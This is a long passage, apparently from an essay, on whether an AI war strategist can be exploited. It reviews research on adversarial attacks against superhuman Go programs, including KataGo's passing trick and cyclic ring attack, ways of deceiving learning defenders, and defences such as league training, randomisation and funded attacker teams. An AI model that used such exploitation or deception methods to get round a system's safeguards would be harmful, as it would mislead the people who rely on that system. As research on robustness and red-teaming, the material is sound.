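Arora and colleagues prove that every learning method has some opponent with unlimited memory against which its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This means the method's average loss per round from choosing badly never shrinks to zero. If the opponent remembers only the last m moves, the learner can do better by holding each choice for a batch of more than m rounds. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent is reacting only to the current choice, so the batch's average result is a fair guide to that choice.

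With a fixed list of options, policy regret then grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Leaving constants aside, average regret per round falls to a tenth after 1,000 rounds and a hundredth after a million, but a war offers few such rounds.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends the analysis to games in which each round has several steps. Efficient learning is impossible in general if the opponent has unlimited memory or keeps changing how it reacts. Even an opponent with a short memory and fixed reactions can be too hard to learn about when the learner has a vast number of possible strategies. The learner can succeed if such an opponent also responds similarly to similar strategies.

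Governments remember old attacks and change their methods, which puts them closer to the hopeless cases. But these results are about the worst possible opponent. Real enemies forget some things, tire of fighting, and often respond to similar threats in similar ways.

### Misleading a strategist that learns

An opponent who knows the adviser is learning can choose what the adviser learns. Researchers have studied this in security games, where a defender decides how often to guard each target and an attacker observes those frequencies before striking. Such models have helped schedule security at Los Angeles airport and on US flights.

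*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 at either target, while the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, which makes the targets equally attractive to the attacker. By the usual convention, the attacker then strikes A, expecting to gain 3/4 while the defender expects to lose 1/4.

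Now suppose the defender has to learn the attacker's preferences by watching it, and the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes the targets are equally tempting and guards each half the time. The attacker strikes A and expects to gain 3/2, twice as much as before. The defender's expected loss also doubles, to 1/2.

In this model, the attacker always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to play its maximin strategy, the plan that is best against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have worked out that plan without observing the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning. The adviser could be deceived in a similar way. If the country across the sea withdrew its patrols whenever the adviser's state sent ships into the strait, the adviser might conclude that this enemy gives way under pressure, and so recommend a strike.

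The learner can defend itself by changing how it uses what it learns. In the example, the defender could guard B slightly less than what it has learned implies. An attacker pretending to value both targets equally would then have to strike B to keep up the pretence, and would gain less than by being honest. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar remedy for a poacher who pretends to value two conservation areas equally. The remedy removes the incentive to lie, and the defender loses only 0.005 against a poacher who really does value them equally. The paper also shows that the loss from ignoring deception can be arbitrarily large.

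These remedies depend on the liar continuing to act in line with its lie. The airport-style model assumes that it will, because a sudden change of behaviour would alert the defender. That is reasonable when attacks recur for years, but a country at war may need to surprise the adviser only once, and would not mind being found out afterwards. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) extends the calculation of the best lie well beyond security games, so an enemy with a good model of the adviser can calculate its lie instead of relying on intuition.

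### The minimax guarantee and its limits in war

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, a strategist can play so that studying it gives an opponent no advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each side in such a game has a strategy that guarantees it at least the value of the game on average, whatever the other side does. This minimax guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy in full, provided it cannot predict the random choices. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. Training can approach such a strategy in some games, although DORA shows that superhuman play can still be far from one.

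Even with this guarantee, the value of the game may be a probable defeat if the enemy has the stronger position. The guarantee also applies to an average over many games, but the leader has only one war. According to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), standard learning algorithms secure at least the value of the game in the long run, but an opponent who knows the algorithm can still make it lose something along the way. With the best setting, the total loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round becomes small over thousands of rounds but may not over a dozen major decisions.

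War also tends to violate the theorem's conditions, partly because it often involves more than two parties. Seven-player Diplomacy is still zero-sum, since the players compete for a fixed prize, but a player who follows an equilibrium strategy no longer has the theorem's guarantee. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, but the other players may be following a different equilibrium, and allies whose orders don't match get nothing from their alliance.

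Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA for this version. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, below the 14.3% expected of an equally strong player, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. When two DORAs that differed only in their random starting points each played among copies of the other, they scored 7.5% and 3.2%. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes later agents that play better with people by staying close to human habits.

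A player can still win without the guarantee. SearchBot also computed an approximate equilibrium each turn, starting from a model of human play, and Gray and colleagues found that it scored 26.6% against people online. But like the adviser's 60 wins, that result came against a particular population.

Countries at war also share interests, since both usually prefer a settlement to mutual ruin. A strategist can still calculate the best result it can guarantee, but playing for that result may be a mistake. Suppose two countries each lose 1 if both show restraint and 2 if both escalate. If only one escalates, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Escalating guarantees a loss of no more than 2, while restraint risks a loss of 3. But if both countries escalate for that reason, each loses 2, when they could have lost only 1 each by both showing restraint.

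An opponent can also exploit a player that learns during such games. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* describes a 2018 result in which a seller repeatedly facing a buyer that uses a common learning algorithm can take the entire benefit of the trade, more than it could take from a buyer who reasoned strategically. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that a stricter kind of learner can limit its opponent to roughly what the opponent would get by announcing its strategy first and letting the learner respond.

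Finally, the theorem applies only to a strategy computed for a game with fixed moves and payoffs. In a war, each side hides some of its weapons and invents others during the war. If a naval simulator has no submarines, a strategy that nobody can exploit in the simulator may be easy for an enemy with submarines to exploit at sea.

The minimax guarantee fits some narrower military problems quite well, such as varying patrol routes so that an enemy who watches for months cannot predict the next one. In these problems, two sides have nearly opposite aims and the rules change slowly. The guarantee does not cover the adviser's recommendation to strike first, because a strike could bring in other countries and destroy a settlement that both sides would have preferred.

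## How superhuman Go programs were beaten, patched and beaten again

Go, unlike war, meets every condition of the minimax theorem, so a strategy that nobody can exploit must exist. Nobody can compute it, because the game has around 10^172 possible positions. A program can play far better than any human and still fall well short of that strategy. KataGo, an open-source program that professionals use to study the game, is that strong, yet Wang and colleagues beat it with a program that loses to beginners.

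### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, and dead if its owner cannot save it.

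A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules in these experiments, each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection in areas that only their stones border. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

### How KataGo learns and searches

David Wu published KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes a position and produces a policy, which gives each possible next move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can play from the policy alone or use both outputs to guide a search.

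The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and each addition counts as a visit. To decide where to look next, it starts from the current position and repeatedly steps to the move with the highest score:

score = average value + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here p is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of positions the search has examined beyond that move, N is the number it has examined from the current position onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has hardly explored. Once the search has used up its visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

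On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network and applies the same rule in reverse, so it assumes an opponent that evaluates positions as KataGo does. If the network evaluates some kind of position wrongly, the search may visit the moves that lead there only a few times.

KataGo learns by self-play. After each batch of games, training adjusts the policy to imitate the moves the search chose and the value to predict who won. The 2022 version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games. They estimated that its training took at least 15,881 GPU-days (days of running one Nvidia V100 chip). Without search, it played like a weak professional. With 4,096 visits a move, it was already much stronger than the best humans.

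### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in almost the same way, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it drew a move from KataGo's policy, so it could find moves that worked only because KataGo would answer them badly.

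The attacker's network started out random and would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions. They moved on to a stronger version each time the attacker won more than half its games. Later they gave KataGo more and more search. A trained attacker only approximates the best response, so its results give a lower bound on how exploitable KataGo is.

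### The passing trick and its patch

The first attack took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. The attacker secured one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo could have captured those stones, but while they remained on the board, it could not score the empty areas around them. It passed without capturing them, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead.

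In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86.

One objection is that the win depended on the scoring rules, since human players would have agreed to remove the stray stones. However, KataGo had trained under these rules, among others, and the researchers had switched off its options for playing in a more human way. A more serious limitation is that the trick stopped working once KataGo used as few as 32 visits.

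The researchers patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass while it still had a legal move outside permanently safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a shared area loses stones there, so both should leave it alone. With no other moves left, the patched KataGo had to play there when it should have passed. Another attacker learned to set up such positions, and it beat the patched version but lost to the original.

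### The ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo. This took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute, which 100 such chips could supply in about three weeks. The result was the cyclic attack, which runs as follows:

1. The attacker places a small group where KataGo will want to surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
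3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties and captures all of it, usually winning the game at a stroke.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would, but it tends to play elsewhere. For most of the game it typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring. An AI strategist's stated confidence could likewise fail to warn of defeat, because the same flawed judgement would produce both the plan and the confidence.

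The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) when it used 4,096 visits per move. The patch did not cause the weakness, since the attacker did slightly better against the unpatched version, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

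The researchers also took five positions in which KataGo had made a mistake with a million visits and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

### Weak players with a winning trick

A Go novice among the researchers beat both attackers. The cyclic attacker also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A ranking of KataGo's possible opponents by general skill would have put the cyclic attacker near the bottom. The leader could similarly underestimate the country across the sea by judging it on its past wars.

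The attack also worked, though much less often, against programs the attacker had never played. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, a program whose earlier version had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies in these games, so its predictions were often wrong.

People were better at transferring the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on KGS, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones, a lead with which a human professional would beat anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the ring against further programs,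 including Tencent's FineArt, which is not open to the public.

For an AI strategist, this is more worrying than the 97.3%. Finding the trick took about a million practice games, but a person could learn it from a few game records and use it on systems built by someone else. If several allies used strategists trained in similar ways, an enemy might find a weakness by practising on the least guarded one and then use it against all of them.

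### Three attempts at a defence

Wu responded in December 2022 with adversarial training, or training a system on attacks against it. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

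In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more of this training and two other defences. They expected Go to be a favourable setting for finding a defence that worked, because the programs were already far better than people and an attacker could only make legal moves. Newly trained attackers still beat every defence.

| Defence | New attack | Win rate at lower search | Win rate at higher search | Attack's compute, as a share of the victim's |
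|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% at 512 | – | 6% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic with a bigger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round cyclic | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
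| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" cyclic | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer network | Retrained cyclic | – | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues estimated the compute shares. Their estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher than Wang and colleagues', so the table lists the original attack as 10% rather than 14%. KataGo's main networks are superhuman even at the lowest search level in the table.

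**Training on attack positions.** By December 2023, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year. A retrained cyclic attacker still beat it, and so did another attacker using a new method, the "gift" attack. In this attack, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and needs to capture one back. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and the attacker sets up the position so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo lost this way even though it had trained under the rule and its network received a signal marking the forbidden moves.

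In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the resulting network was losing to a cyclic attack with a larger, oblong ring.

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence to test whether new attacks would eventually stop working. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. Then they trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. Each new KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker when given at least 16 visits. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer than its predecessors, beat every version of KataGo, including the last.

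The researchers also trained an attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions. It found another attack that uses a ring of stones, which they called "atari" after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, this attacker first leads KataGo to form bamboo joints, an arrangement of stones that is often efficient because its connections are strong. The attack therefore exploits a habit that serves KataGo well in normal games.

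The defence also weakened the program's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network beat the hardened one in 66% of their games. A strategist hardened in this way might lose somewhat more often to ordinary enemies, so its record would look worse even if it had become safer against enemies who had studied it.

**A different network design.** KataGo and the other programs known to lose to the ring attack probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that with 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans. The original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

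Most of that attack's 467% compute share comes from training the original attacker. Retraining it took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer program.

### Why people see one trick and the program does not

The cyclic attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. These differences are trivial to a person, because the defense is always to capture the inner group in time. A novice who hears this once can apply it to a ring of any shape.

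KataGo's network never receives the advice in that form. Training only improves its estimates on the positions it meets, so it may not learn a general rule about rings. It may learn instead that particular shapes are dangerous, and then an attacker only has to find a shape that training did not cover. The results fit this explanation, since each version of KataGo coped with old rings but failed against new ones.

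To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and had a gap in the other. The activity was fairly similar through the 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few places in the 26th. Adversarial training changed the network in the same places. So the training seems to have changed the relevant part of the network without teaching it a rule that covered every ring.

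Wu suggested that a convolutional network judges whether a group is alive by a local method that fails on larger groups. The failure is loosely like that of a person who walks round a circular corridor counting exits and might count the same ones again without noticing. The transformer also lost, which suggests that convolution is not the cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe.

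They now suspect that self-play caused the weakness. In training, KataGo always played an opponent of equal strength that judged positions the same way. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither gets much practice at defending one, and the error can remain after 57 million games. The adviser's 54 war games against officers from one staff college could have left a similar gap.

### How much of this applies to an AI strategist

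The attackers could query KataGo's network without limit and play a million practice games against it. An enemy without a copy of the AI strategist could not do this. Pelrine needed neither the software nor the million games, but only because a program with both had already found the trick. Keeping an AI strategist's software secret is therefore valuable, but less so if anyone can buy a similar system.

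KataGo also could not learn while under attack. A human who had lost one game to a ring would be wary in the next, and a strategist that learned between battles might be too. Tseng and colleagues found that training KataGo against an attack they already had took little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. They think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program safe, and they suggest defences that update while an attacker is still searching for a weakness.

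This favours the defender when contests are frequent and a loss does little harm. In a war, a state might discover a new attack on its AI adviser only by losing a fleet to it. Hiring its own attackers in peacetime and fixing the weaknesses they found would be worthwhile, but new attacks still worked against KataGo after nine rounds of this.

More search lowered the win rate of every attack that the table lists at two search levels, and the "atari" attack almost stopped working. This is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading, since an AI strategist with weeks to plan a campaign could search far more than KataGo does in a tournament. But attackers can adjust to more search as well. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker set deeper traps when it beat KataGo at ten million visits. KataGo's fatal mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when it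 searched less. A strategist would also have to search in an imperfect simulation.

Human supervision looks promising too, since an amateur who took over at the right moment could defeat these attacks almost every time. Tseng and colleagues use this idea to define a program as "human-robust" if an ordinary skilled person could never step in and consistently do much better. But their definition has an all-knowing observer choose when the person steps in, and an officer supervising the adviser would have to choose the moment alone. Strong programs often make moves that look wrong to people but turn out to be right, so an officer who overruled every strange order would lose much of the adviser's usefulness.

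Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable and suggest trying the same kind of attack on strong programs in other games.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these experiments. According to its training website, the project released its first official version with transformer networks in July 2026 and began switching its main training run to them in August. The highest-rated network is now a transformer, and the project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones.

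Neither the new design nor the higher ratings show that the weakness has gone. The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. The project includes a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but the 2022 network also looked excellent until it played an opponent trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer is also an imperfect guide because it had far less training than KataGo's main networks.

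A match in July 2026 showed another way to beat a stronger player. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone advantage at the start of each game. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

Shin lost the first game heavily and changed approach for the second. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts Shin's initial advantage at about 17 points and reports that, to protect it, Shin chose an opening with a long sequence of well-known moves. This settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The plan relied on a head start and a simple game, not on a blind spot in KataGo. A country with the larger navy could try something similar against the adviser by avoiding complicated battles and relying on its numbers.

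## Ways to make a strategist harder to exploit

KataGo's developer repaired weaknesses after attackers had found them. The makers of an AI strategist could try to prevent some weaknesses by changing how it trains, how it chooses between plans, how far it looks ahead and whether it learns about its opponent. All of these changes have made game-playing programs stronger. But a stronger program isn't always harder to exploit, so the most useful results come from researchers who also trained an attacker against their program.

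### Training against a league of attackers

A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet the opponents that would beat it. DeepMind added such opponents to the training of AlphaStar, which defeated professional players of the war strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes AlphaStar's training league, which has three kinds of player. Main exploiters train to find weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters train to find weaknesses in the whole league. The main agents train against themselves and earlier versions of every player, so if they forget how to handle an old trick, they lose to it again in training.

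Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared this method with simpler ones in the fighting game Street Fighter. Ding froze the highest-rated programs from each method and trained a new attacker against them.

| Training method | Training steps | Best rating (left / right player) | Attacker's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent against the game's built-in opponent | – | – | 99% / 99% |
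| Two programs learning against each other | 46 million | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| PSRO, which trains against a calculated mix of past opponents | about 170 million | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | about 640 million | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training beat single-agent training by only about five points. It took 14 times as many steps as having two programs learn together and produced far higher ratings, but the attacker did about equally well against programs trained either way. People could also beat the trained programs rather consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

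These programs were not very strong, since the built-in opponent could beat most of them, and a league on AlphaStar's scale might do better. But the results show why a strategist's makers shouldn't treat success inside their own league as proof of safety. A state could set up a league for the adviser by training officers solely to beat it. That would test the adviser harder than its 54 war games did, but a foreign navy might still try something none of those officers had thought of.

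### Approximating an equilibrium

Developers can also look for a strategy that is hard for any opponent to exploit, without training against particular attackers. In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists. The classic way to find it in poker is counterfactual regret minimisation. At each decision point, the program calculates how much better each option would have done, which is called its regret, and shifts towards the options with the most regret. Its average strategy over the whole run approaches an equilibrium.

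DeepStack and Libratus used methods from this family to beat professionals at two-player Texas hold'em, where an opponent can hold only 1,326 hands. In Stratego, the pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, far too many for the methods that worked in poker.

Plain self-play can handle large games but may cycle between strategies, as when a player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back. Newer methods reduce this cycling by rewarding varied play and limiting how much the program changes at each step. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested whether these simple changes are enough. They chose five games small enough for a computer to find the exact best response, including a version of noughts and crosses in which neither player sees the other's marks. The program and its best-responding opponent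 each played both seats, so exploitability was the opponent's average winnings.

Over 7,000 training runs, PSRO and other elaborate methods did not outperform the simple ones. Rudolph and colleagues warn that they tested only a few versions of the elaborate methods, and only for ten million steps each. Still, the result suggests that a developer may not need a league to reduce exploitability.

In larger games, researchers have to train an attacker and measure how much it wins. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) did this for Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, in which players hold hidden digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all their hands. The researchers saved versions of Solly throughout its training and trained attackers against each version for a million steps. In the three-player game, where the most anyone can gain in a round is 2, the attackers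 gained about 1.0 a round against a version that had trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against the versions that had trained longest.

Longer training made Solly much harder to exploit, although the attackers still made a profit. A better attacker might have gained more, but an attacker with a larger network did not. The test also pitted only one attacker against two copies of Solly. Two attackers working together might have done more damage, and an AI strategist could easily face two allied countries.

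Results in competitive Pokémon are much less encouraging. Each player brings a team of six creatures, and there are roughly 10^139 possible teams. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams, then trained an attacker against the best agent for each number of teams. After three million steps, the attackers won about 100% of their games against all four agents.

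The best one-team agent won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But after enough successive games, strong players adapted and beat it.

Training on more teams did not solve the problem, and it made the agent weaker on a familiar team. The one-team agent beat the 30-team agent in 92 of 100 games on a team both had trained on, but the 30-team agent won 67 of 100 on unfamiliar teams. The adviser's makers would similarly have to choose between preparing it thoroughly for the border and moderately well for many kinds of war.

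### Two programs that kept beating people

Stratego provides the best evidence that a program can keep winning while a strong opponent studies it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos and its match against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. They played 20 games over three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses and prepare between games. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, and he received an extra $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

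This is better evidence than the earlier record of DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games online, but Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had already left the site where it played. Its opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a flaw they could use repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games at the same event two years later.

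The Generals.io agent built by Straka, Lisý and Schmid also kept winning, and it trained without a league. A single frozen version came first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public ladder. It beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67, even though every ranked game was public. Over those 256 games against an unchanging opponent, that player had plenty of opportunity to find a simple trick for beating it.

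These results make it hard to argue that people will always eventually learn to beat a strong program. But they come from games against people, and KataGo also looked unbeatable by people until they learned how to beat it from a program trained to attack it. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. If a superhuman player costs so little, an enemy with a good simulator and a copy of the strategist could probably afford to train an attacker.

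### Choosing at random

The enemy's analysts know that the adviser tends to commit its reserves early, but this knowledge is much less useful to them if the adviser does so unpredictably.

Suppose the enemy can either attack in earnest or feint. With invented payoffs, committing early gains 1 against a real attack and loses 3 to a feint, while waiting loses 1 to a real attack and gains 1 against a feint. If the adviser commits early with probability p, its average result is

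- against a real attack: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- against a feint: −3p + (1 − p) = 1 − 4p

The two are equal when p is 1/3, and the adviser then loses 1/3 on average whatever the enemy does. If the adviser always commits early, an enemy that knows this can feint and make it lose 3.

Ataraxos randomises in this way before the first move, drawing a new arrangement of its pieces for each game. It surrounds its flag with bombs only about two thirds of the time. Its training began with strong pressure towards varied play, which Sokota and colleagues gradually relaxed. They found that if they relaxed it too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost its variety, stopped learning well and was often easy to exploit.

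People in a headquarters could undo the randomness. If a general blocks half of the early commitments because they look reckless, p falls to 1/6. An enemy that notices can attack in earnest and inflict an average loss of 2/3, twice as much as before. The general might have a good reason for each veto and still make the adviser easier to beat. Randomising also fails if the enemy can read the orders after the adviser has chosen.

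### Searching before each decision

Search lets a program re-evaluate its moves in the current position. Before each move, Ataraxos guesses the opponent's hidden pieces many times, plays out its candidate moves under those guesses, and becomes more likely to choose the ones that turn out best. The search takes about 1.3 seconds per move and raised its rating from 2095 to 2218.

Search also helped against an opponent who had already played the program. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, Ataraxos without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21. With search it won the next series 31 to 14, even though Niemeijer had just played 50 games against a program that chose its openings in the same way.

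Ataraxos uses its own network to play both sides in these simulated games, but a real opponent may behave differently. Ataraxos therefore keeps its final choice close to the move it would have made without search. When the researchers removed this limit, its rating dropped to 1733, far below its rating without search. The search was exploiting quirks of its own network that other opponents didn't share. An AI strategist that planned for weeks against a simulated enemy could make the same mistake.

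*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) measured how search affects exploitability in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The reigning champion, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin's agent samples cards the opponent might hold, tries plans for its turn against each sample, and picks the plan with the best average result. The method is unsound in theory because a plan that works when the cards are known may fail when they are hidden. It still won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, while the same network without search won 26.8%.

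Rubin then trained attackers against ByteRL and two versions of the search agent. The attackers' win rates levelled off at 90.1% against ByteRL, 61.9% against a version that sampled 16 possible worlds, and 69.3% against one that sampled 64. The 16-world version had won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so a leader comparing only head-to-head results would have seen no reason to prefer either. Yet the attackers' win rate was 28 percentage points lower against the 16-world version.

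The 28-point gap comes from an imperfect comparison. The version in the head-to-head games used 64 samples and did not know the opponent's deck, whereas the attacked version used 16 and knew the deck, and that knowledge probably helped it. Rubin also did not attack the version that won the 10,000 games. But the attacked versions ran under the same conditions except for the number of samples. The one with more samples was easier to exploit, so more computing at decision time may not always make a strategist safer.

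### Learning about the opponent during play

The programs described so far all kept the same strategy from one game to the next. A program that learns about its opponents can win more from weak ones, and could in principle detect when an opponent has started to counter its strategy.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent that reads all its earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards, it won an average of 1.10 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand against flawed opponents from its training and 1.16 against flawed opponents it had never met. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52 respectively, so about half its profit came from learning during play.

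The agent also stayed close to even against an equilibrium player. This is a weak test of safety, though Murgoci and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the agent did not give up sound play to exploit weak opponents. An equilibrium player doesn't look for mistakes, so even someone who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against it. None of the opponents in the evaluation adapted to the agent's play, either, so the results don't show how the agent would cope with an enemy that set out to mislead it.

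The choice between exploiting an opponent and staying safe depends on how likely the opponent is to have prepared a counter. Take the earlier rock-paper-scissors pool, against which always choosing rock gained 0.25 a game. Someone who plays rock a share w of the time, and otherwise mixes equally, gains 0.25w a game against this pool but loses w to an opponent who always plays paper. If c is the chance of meeting that opponent, the average result is

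0.25w(1 − c) − wc

This is positive only if c is below 20%. A smaller w reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss but doesn't change the 20% threshold.

Against the militias, c was probably tiny, so it made sense for the adviser to exploit their mistakes. It is much higher against a navy whose analysts have followed all six campaigns, so a sensible adviser would switch to the plan that is hardest to exploit, even if that plan looks less impressive. We can't tell from this adviser's record whether it would switch, because it has never needed to.

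### Testing with funded attackers

The leader could find out how the adviser copes with a prepared enemy by paying people to become one:

1. Freeze the version of the adviser that would be used in the war.
2. Hire a team that had no part in building it, and pay the team more for each win.
3. Decide what the team may have, such as records of past campaigns, the right to put questions to the adviser, or a full copy.
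4. At fixed points in the team's spending, run new contests and record how often its best plan wins.
5. Repeat the test with other teams.

Two practices from the game experiments are worth copying. Angliss and colleagues started their attackers from a program that imitated human players, because an attacker that starts from scratch may never win a game to learn from. Before attacking the search agents, Rubin repeated a published attack on ByteRL and got almost the same result, 90.1% against the original 90.4%. This check makes the attackers' poorer results against the search agents more believable. If a team has never beaten any other system, its failure to beat the adviser provides little reassurance.

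The result should be a curve showing how the attackers' win rate changes with the resources they use. In Rubin's experiment, the attack on ByteRL reached a 90% win rate within 50 of 250 rounds of training, while the attacks on the search agents levelled off much lower. If the win rate is still rising when the resources run out, the final figure is only a minimum for what attackers could achieve with more.

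Suppose two advisers both have 60 wins and no losses, and the leader tests both. The numbers are invented:

| What the attackers had | Time and funding | Adviser A's losses | Adviser B's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special preparation (the existing record) | None | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Records of the six campaigns | One month | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Records of the six campaigns | Six months | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
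| A full copy | One month | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| A full copy | Six months | 97 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

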